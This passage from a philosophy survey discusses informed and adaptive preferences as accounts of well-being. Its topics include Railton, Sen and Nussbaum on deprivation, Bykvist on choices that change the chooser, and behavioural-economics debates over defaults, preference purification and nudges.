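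These cases therefore do not show that we must idealise. The theories disagree more clearly about someone whose mistake never comes to light. Suppose a man buys a painting because he believes it is by Vermeer, and comes to want it for its own sake. It is a forgery, and he would lose all interest in it if he knew. He dies happy without finding out. If he wanted to own a real Vermeer, that desire was frustrated, but his desire to own this particular painting was satisfied. On Murphy's view, we should not dismiss the satisfied desire merely because it came from a false belief. On Sobel's view, he did not want the painting as it really was. People may reasonably disagree about whether owning it was good for him, so the case is weak evidence for either theory.

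### David and the music festival

Railton's theory was meant both to identify a person's good with natural facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion and to explain why those facts give that person reasons. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the theory cannot do both for things that are good in themselves.

David is miserable in a foreign country. He feels like turning on the radio, though it has only boring news, and he does not know that there is a music festival near his flat. Suppose that listening to music is intrinsically good for him. According to Railton's theory, an ideal David would then want the actual David to want to go. Zhuang asks how we could tell this and finds three possibilities, each of which seems bad for Railton:

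- We cannot tell. The theory then relies on personal desires that it does not explain, so what is good for David comes down to what David thinks is good for him, which is circular.
- We can tell from David's present state, because he is already a fan of music. But some people who have never heard music would love it if they did. And if his good depends on his present desires, it is not independent of his mind.
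- We can tell from his idealised state, because he would become a fan if he had full information. But the actual David may have no feeling for music at all, and it is not clear why another David's enthusiasm should give him a reason to go.

Someone might reply that we can often guess what others would want because people share many interests. Zhuang answers that these shared interests explain why our guesses succeed but not why the theory is true. We think it obvious that Lonnie's ideal self would want him to be healthy, but only because we want to be healthy ourselves. Another reply is that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and music is a means to it. Zhuang objects that most people also value things like friendship and justice for their own sake.

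The charge of circularity seems mistaken. There can be a fact about what an ideal David would want even if nobody can discover it, and wanting something is not the same as thinking it good. But a defender of Railton would do best to accept that David's good depends on his present state. Railton wanted a person's good to be independent of people's opinions about it, not of that person's psychology. David might believe that music is bad for him and be wrong because of facts about his temperament.

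David's present state includes more than his present desires. If he has never heard music but would love it at once, he already has the capacity to enjoy it. This covers the people who would become fans, and it connects David's good to him as he is now rather than to an ideal David with a different temperament. If he would enjoy the festival only after years of training, the connection is weaker, and music tonight may do him no more good than caviar does Griffin.

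This does not yet show that David has a reason to go to the festival. He wants to listen to the radio and has no desire to hear any music. Anyone who thinks the other man has a reason to try pineapple should also think David has a reason to go. But someone who thinks reasons must come from desires a person already has will want to know what else David cares about. He does at least want to stop feeling miserable, and the festival would probably help with that.

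## Preferences formed by deprivation or changed by a choice

Full-information accounts correct preferences that rest on ignorance. It is less clear what they can do about adaptive preferences, which people have because better options were closed to them. A woman who has never had clean water may not want it. If her good depends on what she wants, it seems to follow that she isn't missing anything.

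### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. The social theorist Jon Elster took the fox as his model of an adaptive preference. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster meant an unconscious process. Wanting something out of reach is painful, and dropping the desire relieves the pain.

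Elster asked what a utilitarian should say about the fox in the fable of the sour grapes. If only satisfied wants matter, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them, so his preference is a poor justification for withholding them. If people adapted completely to whatever they were given, every policy would satisfy them equally well, and a utilitarian would have no basis for choosing between policies.

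Learning, deliberate self-training and resignation can each be mistaken for the fox's change of preference. A fox who climbs up and tastes the grapes may learn that they are sour. He will still refuse them if someone lowers the branch, whereas a fox who has only adapted will probably want them again. This test is not always reliable, because a woman who gave up hope of an education at twelve may have no wish for one at fifty, even if a college opens next door. A Stoic may also train herself to want only what she can get, but she decides to change her desires and knows why they are fading, while the fox's desire changes without his knowledge. Someone who is merely resigned need not change his preferences at all. A prisoner can stop planning his escape and still prefer to be free, much as Sidgwick's prudent man stopped longing for perfect health without thinking it any less good.

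Elster's model does not fit everyone whose wants are limited by deprivation. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because wanting them was painful, but a woman who has never had clean water may never have felt a painful desire for it. Her preference is still adaptive in the wider sense used here.

### Why Sen and Nussbaum distrust desires

In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, the economist Amartya Sen (1987) argues that deprived people have good reason to want little. They may see no prospect of change, or accept the existing order as legitimate. Taking pleasure in small mercies and wanting only what seems feasible protect them from disappointment, but also hide their deprivation from anyone who measures it by happiness or satisfied desires.

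Suppose a mother wants enough food, clean water, a doctor and a school for her daughter, but has only the food, so one of her four desires is satisfied. If she stops wanting the other three, all her desires are satisfied, though she is no healthier and her daughter still cannot read.

Sen proposes judging people's well-being by what they can do and be, such as being well nourished, avoiding preventable disease, or appearing in public without shame. We can observe some of these without asking anyone what they want. When he wrote, there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America but only 97 in developing countries. He calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's.

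Adaptation can also make deprivation worse. Sen treats a household as a group whose members cooperate but also bargain over who gets what. Other things being equal, a member who attaches less value to her own well-being gets a worse deal. So a woman who has learned to ask for little is likely to receive little, which may teach her to ask for even less. Earning money outside the home can interrupt this cycle. Sen cites a study by Zarina Bhatty of women making cheap cigarettes in Allahabad, most of whom said their families treated them better because of their earnings.

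The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes women she met in India. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage, which she seems to have thought painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln and did not protest that women there did heavier work than men for less pay. Nussbaum argues that if we treat all existing preferences as equally authoritative, we cannot criticise the arrangements these women put up with.

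A preference theorist can reply that putting up with something is different from preferring it. Jayamma knew that protest would not change her wages, so her silence does not show that she would have turned down equal pay. Nussbaum herself doubts whether Vasanti's willingness to endure abuse should be called a preference. But some people do not want the better option even when someone offers it to them, and the reply is less convincing in their case.

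### The widows of Singur

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, researchers surveyed the health of people in Singur, a rural area near Calcutta (Lal and Seal 1949, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*). Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only about one in forty widows did, a comparison Sen made famous in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Widows in rural Bengal often had very hard lives, so they probably weren't that much healthier than the widowers.

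The widows may have had a lower standard for what counted as normal health, or been less willing to complain. Age may also explain part of the gap. Men usually married younger women, and widows seldom remarried, so the widows could have been younger on average than the widowers.

Whatever explains these answers, they were about the widows' health, not their preferences. A widow who thought constant tiredness was normal might have said she was well and still have welcomed a cure. The survey is therefore good evidence that we shouldn't measure people's health just by asking them. It would count against preference theories only if the widows' low expectations had also changed what they wanted.

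### Would full information help?

Nussbaum also visited a village in Andhra Pradesh where the women were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they did not think they were malnourished or that their conditions were unhealthy. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. A full-information account deals with this case easily. The women had false beliefs about their health, and on this account clean water was good for them all along because they would have wanted it if they had known the facts.

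Vasanti's case is harder because it is not clear that she lacked facts. She came to see the abuse as a violation of her rights. Through Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy she could have learned what the law said, but not that she deserved better, because Brandt excluded evaluative language. In a story by Rabindranath Tagore that Nussbaum quotes, a wife explains that neglect does not seem unjust to people with low self-regard, and so does not hurt them. A person with such low self-regard might learn every fact about hygiene and still not think that her own comfort mattered.

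An ideal advisor may seem to give the wrong answer if we ask her only about the options a person has. Suppose that Vasanti had no income and nowhere to go. Railton's advisor would imagine being in Vasanti's place and might want her to stay with her husband for now. That could be sensible advice without showing that the marriage was good for her. To recognise the deprivation, we have to ask how the advisor would rank lives that Vasanti couldn't reach, such as one with a safe home and a wage of her own. The advisor would surely prefer that life for her.

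Some adaptive preferences might survive even this. A mother who always eats last and often goes hungry may know that she is anaemic and that her family could spare the food, but still want them to have it. Sen distinguishes people's well-being from their agency, which includes goals beyond their own welfare. So the mother's informed preference may give her a reason to eat last, though doing so is bad for her. A subjectivist can agree as long as the mother also wants to be healthy for her own sake. If she has no such desire, and would not gain one from any amount of information or experience, the subjectivist has no basis for saying that anaemia is intrinsically bad for her, though an objective-list theorist still does.

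### Judging preferences by their origin or their content

One way to identify preferences that deserve less weight is to ask how people came to have them. In the fable of the sour grapes, the fox's preference seems suspect because it changed for a reason he was unaware of. On this view, covert influences undermine autonomy because they prevent people from deciding for themselves what to want.

This test discredits too many preferences. People are unaware of much of what shaped their taste in food, their sense of humour or their choice of friends. A man whose injury stops him from running may take up swimming and come to love it more than he loved running. He might never have formed this preference if he could still run, but it would be strange to give it less weight for that reason.

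The test also misses some cases. A widow might deliberately train herself not to want company because her neighbours shun her. She does this autonomously, as the Stoic does, but she is still lonely in every way an observer could detect. Asking instead whether she endorses her preferences on reflection may not help, because her reflection may draw on the same low expectations that shaped them. If we require her to reflect with full information, we return to the difficulties of describing an ideal self.

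Another way to judge a preference is by what it is for. A preference for going hungry is suspect, however it arose, because going hungry is bad for people. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and the person would probably change it if she could examine it and live in better conditions. The swimmer's preference is not inappropriately adaptive, because swimming is good for him, but the widow's is if she would want company again among kinder neighbours.

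Khader rejects the idea that people with preferences formed by deprivation generally lack autonomy. A woman may accept less food than her brothers and still run a business shrewdly. She may even accept less food because she correctly judges that her family would punish her for asking for more. In that case she has made the best of bad options, and outsiders who set out to reform her desires have misunderstood her.

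Subjectivists cannot use Khader's full test to define a person's good, for the same reason they cannot dismiss the wish to count blades of grass as worthless. They could keep only the requirement that the person would change her mind in better conditions, but they would then have to say which conditions are better. A villager and a city dweller who swapped places for a year might both find that their tastes had changed.

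People may object that both kinds of test are patronising. Nussbaum reports that critics accuse feminists of brainwashing women who already had their own ideas of what was right. She answers that tradition and intimidation can shape even people's desire for basic liberties, so refusing to question existing desires may not serve democracy well. Her political goal is also to make things possible for people without making them do those things, so someone who has enough to eat can still choose to fast.

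This is a good defence of building a well in a village where nobody has asked for one, since anyone can ignore the well, but a less complete defence of a programme that sets out to change what people want. For such cases, Khader proposes that development workers deliberate with the people concerned, who may know things about their situation that the workers do not. Nussbaum also points out that the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the improvements and would not choose to go back. Their approval matters, but people can be glad of a change because it has altered what they want, and they might have been just as glad of a different one.

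### Choices that change the chooser

Some ordinary choices change the preferences of the person who makes them. Parents often come to care about things that bored them before, and emigrants may acquire the tastes and standards of their new country. *Well-being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) describes a philosopher who must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden. Whichever life she chooses, she will then prefer it to the other.

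In his other example, a man is deciding whether to marry. If he marries, he will develop perfectionist ideas about marriage, think his own falls short, and wish he had stayed single. If he stays single, his standards will be lower and he will wish he had married.

The table below shows the numbers Bykvist uses for each choice. A positive number means the person favours a life, a negative number means they dislike it, and zero means they are neutral about it.

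| Life led | Attitude to that life | Attitude to the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| Sweden | 8 | 6 |
| Married | −2 | 0 |
| Single | 6 | 8 |

We could go by what each person prefers now. If the philosopher now prefers Oxford, Oxford is better for her. This gives a definite answer, and it fits the way people hold ideals. As Bykvist says, someone who wants to be honest wants to be honest even in a future where he no longer cares about honesty. But if the philosopher moves to Sweden and loves it there, it is hard to see why an outlook she abandoned years ago should determine how well her life is going.

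We could instead judge the options by the preferences each person will have after choosing. Then Oxford is better for the philosopher if she goes there, and Sweden is better if she goes there instead. For the man, whichever life he chooses will be the worse one. To find out which option is better, each of them would first have to predict their own choice. Bykvist objects that once someone believes she will choose an option, she has nothing left to deliberate about.

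### Counting only the life one leads

A more cautious rule applies only when a person's possible selves agree. One life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. Bykvist shows that this rule, though it seems hard to deny, conflicts with another attractive principle, namely that a life is good for someone if and only if she would favour it while leading it.

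Suppose a woman without children would feel neutral about her life (0) and dislike the idea of being a parent (−2). As a parent, she would favour her life (6) but favour a childless one even more (8). She would prefer the childless life either way, so the first principle implies that it is better for her. But she would favour the life she was leading only if she were a parent, so the second principle implies that being a parent is good for her and being childless is not. The childless life then cannot be better.

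With three lives, the rule about agreement can even produce a cycle. Imagine that a person could live in Athens, Berlin or Cairo, and would rank them as follows:

- In Athens: Cairo, Athens, Berlin
- In Berlin: Athens, Berlin, Cairo
- In Cairo: Berlin, Cairo, Athens

The Athens and Berlin selves both prefer Athens to Berlin, the Berlin and Cairo selves both prefer Berlin to Cairo, and the Cairo and Athens selves both prefer Cairo to Athens. Each self has a coherent ranking, but the rule implies that each city is better for the person than one of the others and worse than the third.

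Bykvist therefore gives up this rule. On his view, we should compare the attitudes a person would have to each life while leading it, which are the numbers in the first column of the table. Sweden is better for the philosopher than Oxford, because she would favour her life in Sweden (8) and feel neutral about her life in Oxford (0). Staying single is better for the man, because he would favour being single (6) and dislike being married (−2), even though as a single man he would wish he had married.

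Bykvist therefore thinks that how someone would feel about a life she never led is irrelevant to how good that life would be for her. Suppose a man would hate both of two lives if he led the first (−20 each) and love both if he led the second (20 each). If we add up all his possible attitudes to each life, both lives score −20 + 20 = 0, so they come out equally good. But he would hate the first life while living it and love the second while living it. He would hate the second life only if he never led it.

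Adding up attitudes also allows irrelevant alternatives to affect the result. Suppose a woman would rate one life at 0, meaning she is neutral about it, and another at 20, whichever of the two she led. The totals are 0 and 40, so the second life is clearly better. Now a third life becomes available, and if she led it she would rate the first at 50 and the second at 5. The totals become 50 and 45, which reverses the ranking. Yet she need not be any wiser in the third life than in the other two, and she may never lead it.

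Bykvist accepts that regret matters, but says that a person's attitude to her life as a whole already takes it into account. Subtracting more for every better life she can imagine could make a life she loves count as a bad one. If she rates her life at 20 and can imagine a blissful one that she rates at 100, subtracting the difference would give her life a value of 20 − 80 = −60.

Information might remove some of these conflicts between possible selves. If the single man would want to be married only as long as he would enjoy it, he may stop wanting it when he learns that he wouldn't. But this won't work if he thinks marriage is sacred, since he may value it whether or not he would enjoy it. We could stipulate that ideal selves want only what is objectively desirable, but then, as Bykvist says, their desires would be redundant in the theory.

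Bykvist's view requires us to compare the strength of attitudes that different possible selves would have. In the philosopher's case this is easy, since favouring a life is clearly more positive than being neutral about it. If she would love both lives, we must judge which she would love more, as with the advisor's marks for life as a nun and life as a jazz singer. Bykvist replies that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath.

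Adaptive preferences are a more serious threat to the view. Nussbaum says that the women in Andhra Pradesh became much more discontented after the government programme. If they had felt fairly positive about their lives before and less so afterwards, Bykvist's rule would imply that the programme had made their lives worse, even though the women were cleaner and would not go back. Bykvist avoids this by assuming that we have already set aside preferences that are not rational, autonomous and authentic. The rule therefore needs a separate test for adaptive preferences.

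Bykvist's argument leaves some room for the women's judgement of their earlier lives, because it concerns people who lead one life and only imagine the other. He sets aside preferences that change during a life. These women have lived both with and without the improvements, so their refusal to go back is better evidence than the Oxford philosopher's dislike of a fiddler's life, which she has never tried.

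## Idealised preferences in economics and public policy

A ministry that designs a pension scheme affects too many people to work out what an ideal advisor would want for each of them. Welfare economists instead look at what people choose, which is easier to find out. Standard neoclassical economics assumes that each person has stable preferences that do not depend on how the options are presented, and that her choices reveal them. If a commuter regularly pays £3 extra for a train that saves her twenty minutes, an economist can infer that she prefers the twenty minutes to the £3, without a theory of the good life or an opinion about how she should spend the time.

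Cost-benefit analysts apply the same method to policies. They add up what those who gain from a policy would pay for it and subtract what those who lose would accept as compensation. The method depends on each person having a definite valuation to report.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes experiments that cast doubt on this. In one, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Both groups faced the same problem, since everyone would go home with either a mug or some money. But the median valuation was $3.12 among those choosing and $7.12 among those selling, probably because people feel losses more keenly than equal gains. Already owning a mug seems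 a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that does not settle whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 was too low.

In another experiment, workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry, were more likely to pick something like a Mars bar over an apple than those who chose just after lunch. This was true even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day.

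### A change of default

The way a choice is presented can affect much larger sums than the price of a mug. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American health care and insurance company that changed its 401(k) plan, a retirement account into which employees pay part of their salary. Before April 1998, employees could join after a year at the company. To do so, they had to fill in a form or make a phone call, and choose what share of their pay to contribute, up to 15 per cent, and how to invest it.

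From 1 April 1998, the company enrolled new employees immediately unless they declined. It put 3 per cent of their pay into a money market fund, which is a cautious investment, and they could change the rate or the fund at any time. Employees already at the company still had to sign up for themselves, although those with less than a year's service no longer had to wait. Madrian and Shea compared people hired in three successive years:

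| Hired in the year from | Could first join | How they joined |
|---|---|---|
| April 1996 | After a year's service | By signing up |
| April 1997 | On 1 April 1998 | By signing up |
| April 1998 | On starting work | Automatically, unless they declined |

The most useful comparison is between the last two groups. Employees in both could contribute during their first year but received no company match until it ended. The groups were fairly similar, except that people hired earlier had been there longer. According to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*, automatic enrolment more than doubled participation among new employees.

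Many of the new employees then kept both the 3 per cent rate and the money market fund, a combination that very few people hired earlier had chosen. After a year's service, the company added 50 cents for each dollar an employee contributed, up to 6 per cent of her pay. Someone earning $40,000 therefore received $600 a year if she contributed 3 per cent ($1,200), but $1,200 if she contributed 6 per cent ($2,400). Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011) quotes a warning from the published version of the study that staying at the default might even reduce total savings within a few years, compared with plans that require employees to make a decision.

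Madrian and Shea attribute this behaviour partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as advice from the company. Inertia probably also explains why some people had not joined earlier. In a graph from later research in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, about 55 per cent of employees who had to sign up for themselves had joined by the second month, and participation peaked at about 80 per cent by the twentieth. Many of those who had not joined by the second month were therefore not opposed to joining.

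The long-run effect of automatic enrolment on saving seems smaller than these participation figures suggest. Choi, Laibson and colleagues compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after nine firms introduced automatic savings policies with 55,937 hired in the year before (*Smaller than We Thought?*, 2024). They estimate that automatic enrolment raises saving by only 0.6 per cent of income in the long run. People whose employers do not enrol them tend to catch up, and people leaving a firm withdraw 42 per cent of the money in their accounts.

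These withdrawals might show that some employees never wanted to save so much, or they might result from the tendency to put too much weight on the present. Choi and colleagues mention this tendency as a possible cause of both the default's initial effect and its later erosion. The employees' behaviour is compatible with either explanation, so we cannot infer from it how much they really want to save.

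### How to purify a preference

Many behavioural economists respond by trying to recover a person's true preference from her inconsistent choices. Infante and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from Hausman, call this preference purification. It has three steps:

1. Identify the error. An economist might decide that employees fail to join a pension plan because they put off the paperwork.
2. Remove its effect. The economist estimates what they would choose if they did not procrastinate, perhaps by studying similar employees who had to decide by a deadline.
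3. Treat what is left as the employees' true preference, and judge the policy by how well it satisfies that preference.

Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised this approach in *Nudge*. They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. These conditions resemble Harsanyi's definition of true preferences. Thaler and Sunstein aim to make people better off by their own standards, so on their view a planner who steers someone towards saving is helping her avoid a mistake rather than imposing the planner's standards on her.

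Purification works well when everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake. If two companies sell identical electricity, and a customer buys from the more expensive one because its tariff is confusing, we can safely assume she would rather pay less.

The mugs are a harder case because either valuation could be the mistaken one. Suppose someone would pay up to $3.12 for a mug but would not sell it for less than $7.12. She may be giving a loss 2.28 times as much weight as an equal gain (7.12 ÷ 3.12 ≈ 2.28). If we call the extra weight a distortion and remove it, her selling price falls to $3.12. But we could instead suppose that people undervalue what they have never owned, and raise her buying price to $7.12. The arithmetic works for both corrections, but we have to decide which valuation is mistaken before we can do it.

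The economists Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker would use a similar correction for medical decisions. They consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who earlier gave some inconsistent answers to questions about hypothetical treatments. The economists would fit a model that includes loss aversion and a distorted response to probabilities to her answers, and then replace the distorted values with those of a consistent chooser. This gives the doctor a definite answer, but it depends on their assumption that expected utility theory describes how the patient ought to choose.

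Expected utility theory can show that someone's choices conflict without showing which is wrong. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between gambles 1 and 2, and then between gambles 3 and 4. The statistician Leonard Savage set out the prizes as if they depended on drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets:

| Ticket | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
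| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Many people, including Savage at first, prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. But in each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble one takes, so only tickets 1 to 11 matter. On those tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3 and gamble 2 is identical to gamble 4. Expected utility theory therefore implies that anyone who prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 should also prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4. A person who accepts this could change either choice, and the theory does not favour one change over the other. She is in the same position as the diner whose preferences among desserts formed a cycle.

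### Fruit or cake

Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. Suppose the cake is at the front on Monday and Joe takes cake, and the fruit is at the front on Tuesday and he takes fruit. Each time he would have paid slightly more for the dish he chose. The director wants to arrange the counter to suit Joe's true preference, so she needs to know which choice was the mistake.

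Joe chose cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday. These choices do not show which he really prefers, and so do not show which choice was the mistake. Joe may care about pleasure as well as health, so anyone who corrects his choice to fruit because it is healthier is relying on their own view of what is good for him.

The director can't avoid the effect of position, because the food has to go somewhere. She could ask Joe a week in advance, but the snack experiment suggests that his answer would depend on how hungry he was when she asked.

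Asking what Joe would choose if he met Thaler and Sunstein's conditions may not give a single answer. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. But he may still be unable to determine how much his health matters compared with his enjoyment, and he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. Infante and colleagues argue that he would break no principle of sound reasoning by following this feeling. If so, even an idealised Joe might choose cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday, depending on which was at the front.

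If we required a rational person to have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner might adopt one, at random if necessary, but it would not be a ranking that Joe had all along. The money-pump argument may give Joe a reason to settle on one dish, but not a reason to choose fruit in particular.

### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues think that behavioural economists expect Joe to have a hidden, consistent preference because they picture a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has a complete and consistent ranking of the options. The shell gives this agent faulty information, makes errors in calculation and fails to carry out the agent's decisions. On this picture, purifying someone's preferences means working out what the inner agent wanted before the shell interfered.

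They object that there is no psychological evidence for such an agent. Kahneman had pointed out that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do. Positing an inner agent explains people's errors but leaves the agent's rationality unexplained.

Psychologists distinguish the fast and automatic System 1 from the slow and reflective System 2. System 2 seems to have evolved later, and Kahneman describes it as helping when System 1 runs into difficulty. A part of the mind that evolved for this purpose need not have a complete set of preferences of its own, so an economist who identifies the inner agent with System 2 and the shell with System 1 can't assume that the inner agent has one.

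Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that a preference theory does not need an inner agent. The theory specifies how well informed and consistent a preference must be to count, and need not make claims about the psychological process behind it. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification in a similar way. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which roughly concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. He argues that purification does not require an inner rational agent if it relies on structural rationality.

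This seems right. Joe could have a definite idealised preference without having an ideal agent inside him, just as a lump of sugar can be soluble without containing a smaller lump that has already dissolved. But the problem in the cafeteria does not depend on assuming such an agent. Joe's attitudes would fit together equally well whether he always preferred cake or always preferred fruit.

### Judging policies by opportunities

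Robert Sugden proposes that we stop looking for Joe's true preference. According to Fumagalli's *Preferences versus opportunities* (2022), Sugden thinks a person is well off if she can choose whatever she might want and be willing to pay for. On this view, having many options is good for her even if her choices among them are inconsistent.

By this standard, the director does not have to find out what Joe really wants, because Joe has the same two options wherever the dishes are. The standard is also simple to apply to people who have adapted to deprivation. A new well benefits a woman who has never had clean water, even if she does not yet want any, because it gives her village a new opportunity.

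The pension plan is a harder test. Under either default, an eligible employee could contribute anything from nothing to 15 per cent of her pay, so her opportunities were the same apart from the trouble of filling in a form. The opportunity standard therefore gives an employer almost no guidance about which default to choose. Sugden could say that this is right, because how much to save is the employee's business. But every plan needs a default, and the choice makes a large difference to what employees do.

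Fumagalli also doubts that we can measure opportunities well enough to compare policies. On Sugden's definition, one policy gives a person more opportunity than another if it offers everything the other does, plus something else she might conceivably want. A cafeteria that adds soup to its fruit and cake offers more opportunity than before. But if it replaces the cake with soup, neither menu contains everything on the other, and the definition does not rank them. A person's opportunities also depend on what other people choose, since Joe can't have the cake if the customer ahead of him takes the last slice.

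Another difficulty is that Sugden's view assumes that people identify with all their own actions, past, present and future. A retired woman who saved nothing at thirty may feel little connection with the person who made that decision. She once had plenty of opportunities, but that does not show that her life is going well now.

### Preferences as evidence

Hausman's alternative is to treat preferences as evidence of welfare. They are good evidence when people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of what would benefit them. He takes a preference to be a person's judgement about how the options compare once she has considered everything she thinks relevant. Such a judgement can be mistaken, and he lists inertia, inattention, overconfidence and addiction among the flaws that should make an analyst cautious.

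So an analyst who accepts Hausman's view does not have to conclude that employees who failed to join the pension plan were better off without it. She can investigate whether retired employees can pay their bills, and she does not need a complete theory of welfare to know that it is usually bad for them if they can't.

Hausman also recommends purifying preferences where possible, so the cafeteria problem affects his view too. He accepts that careful reasoning may not produce a complete ranking. Fumagalli takes up Sarch's objection that someone still has to show that preferences are good evidence. Knowing that health and enjoyment are good for people will not settle cases where theories of welfare disagree about how much each matters, as they may in the choice between fruit and cake. Hausman also admits that people often fail to meet all his conditions at once.

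### A defence of informed preferences

Fumagalli instead defends the view that satisfying informed preferences constitutes welfare. He distinguishes informed preferences from the preferences people happen to have and from the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Informed preferences are those people can form with accurate information and careful judgement. They can rest on incomplete information and be partly inconsistent, and how much information a person needs may depend on the choice she faces. This definition avoids having to guess what SuperReasoner would want.

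To show how economists could identify such preferences, Fumagalli uses an approach developed by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. On this approach, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, however they are presented. If her choices vary with the presentation, it is indeterminate which option is better for her, unless some of the choices were mistakes. Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with the information available to her, and would have chosen differently if she had understood them.

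Suppose an employee stays at the 3 per cent default because she thinks the company's experts recommend it, although her enrolment booklet explains that they do not. If she would have chosen 6 per cent had she understood this, her choice was a mistake, and an economist may disregard it. Joe, by contrast, can see both dishes and knows what they are. Neither of his choices was a mistake in Bernheim's sense, so it is indeterminate whether fruit or cake is better for him.

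An indeterminate valuation can still be useful. Suppose again that someone values a mug at anything from $3.12 to $7.12, depending on how we ask. Selling her one for $2 makes her better off and selling her one for $9 makes her worse off, while at $5 there is no definite answer. Fumagalli thinks people's inconsistencies are rarely widespread enough to stop economists from reconstructing their informed preferences. That may be true of mugs, but with pensions the default can determine whether someone saves anything at all, and then the indeterminate range covers much of what the employer wanted to know.

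Fumagalli's argument for his conditions also faces a difficulty. He argues that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people higher payoffs than satisfying uninformed or inconsistent ones. If we can measure those payoffs without referring to informed preferences, then the payoffs seem to be what makes people well off, and the preferences only indicate them, as Hausman believes. If we can't, the argument assumes what it was meant to show. The best reply is probably that the payoffs consist in people achieving their own goals. Informed preferences then matter because satisfying them helps people get what they already care about, which is close to counting only their actual intrinsic preferences.

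### Deferring to preferences without equating them with value

A government may have reason to respect people's preferences even if preferences do not make anything good. Lenman (2000), in *Preferences in their Place*, distinguishes the claim that a thing's value consists in how citizens rank it from the claim that policy should respond to that ranking. He argues that doubts about objective values, which may draw some economists to the first claim, do not support it.

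He gives the example of Jones, who thinks it is wrong to electrocute sheep because it hurts them. Even if Jones's moral opinion only expresses a preference and does not describe a moral fact, his reason for opposing the practice is the pain it causes the sheep, not his own preference that people not do it. He need not think it would become acceptable if he stopped caring.

The case for the second claim is political. Citizens disagree about what makes a life go well, and in a democracy the government should largely serve their interests as they understand them. A councillor who is convinced that opera is more valuable than ice skating may still vote to build a skating rink if most residents want one. She does so because she thinks the residents are entitled to decide how to spend the town's money, not because she thinks their preference makes skating better. Similarly, people who lose an election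 can accept the result without believing that the winning side was right.

The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius defend a similar position about well-being policy. They argue that governments must, out of respect for persons, avoid assuming any particular theory of well-being, and so should promote what each citizen sees as good for her. As Fumagalli notes, they want governments to look at people's values instead of their preferences. An employee may prefer to spend her whole salary this month but value a secure old age, and on their view policy should give weight to her security.

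Lenman does not think that the appeal to political neutrality justifies leaving decisions to cost-benefit analysis. Some people argue that a neutral government should treat every moral conviction as one more preference and try to satisfy as many preferences as possible. But many liberal philosophers regard this form of utilitarianism as one of the contested doctrines about which a government should be neutral. Lenman accepts that cost-benefit results can inform public debate, as long as they do not replace it. He also cites Donald Hubin's suggestion that people might pay to live in a society that does not settle certain questions by cost-benefit analysis, in which case a cost-benefit analysis could count against using the method for those questions.

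The political argument also gives less support to idealised preferences than the argument from welfare does. If the councillor defers to the residents because they are entitled to decide, she should listen to what they say they want. She can publish the likely costs of the rink and correct false rumours about it, since that helps them decide for themselves. But she would not be deferring to them if she built an opera house because she had calculated that they would want one if fully informed.

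Hausman and Brynn Welch make a related point about nudges. They accept that a default can leave people better off, but worry that it reduces their control over their own choices in a way that giving them reasons does not. Sunstein and Thaler would answer that a planner cannot defer to preferences that do not exist until she arranges the options. This is a good reply if Joe has no view about how the counter is arranged, but he might well have one, for example if he is trying to lose weight and wants the cake out of sight. The director could ask her customers how they want the food arranged and follow their answer, without deciding whether fruit or cake is better for any of them.

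## Combining individual rankings into a group preference

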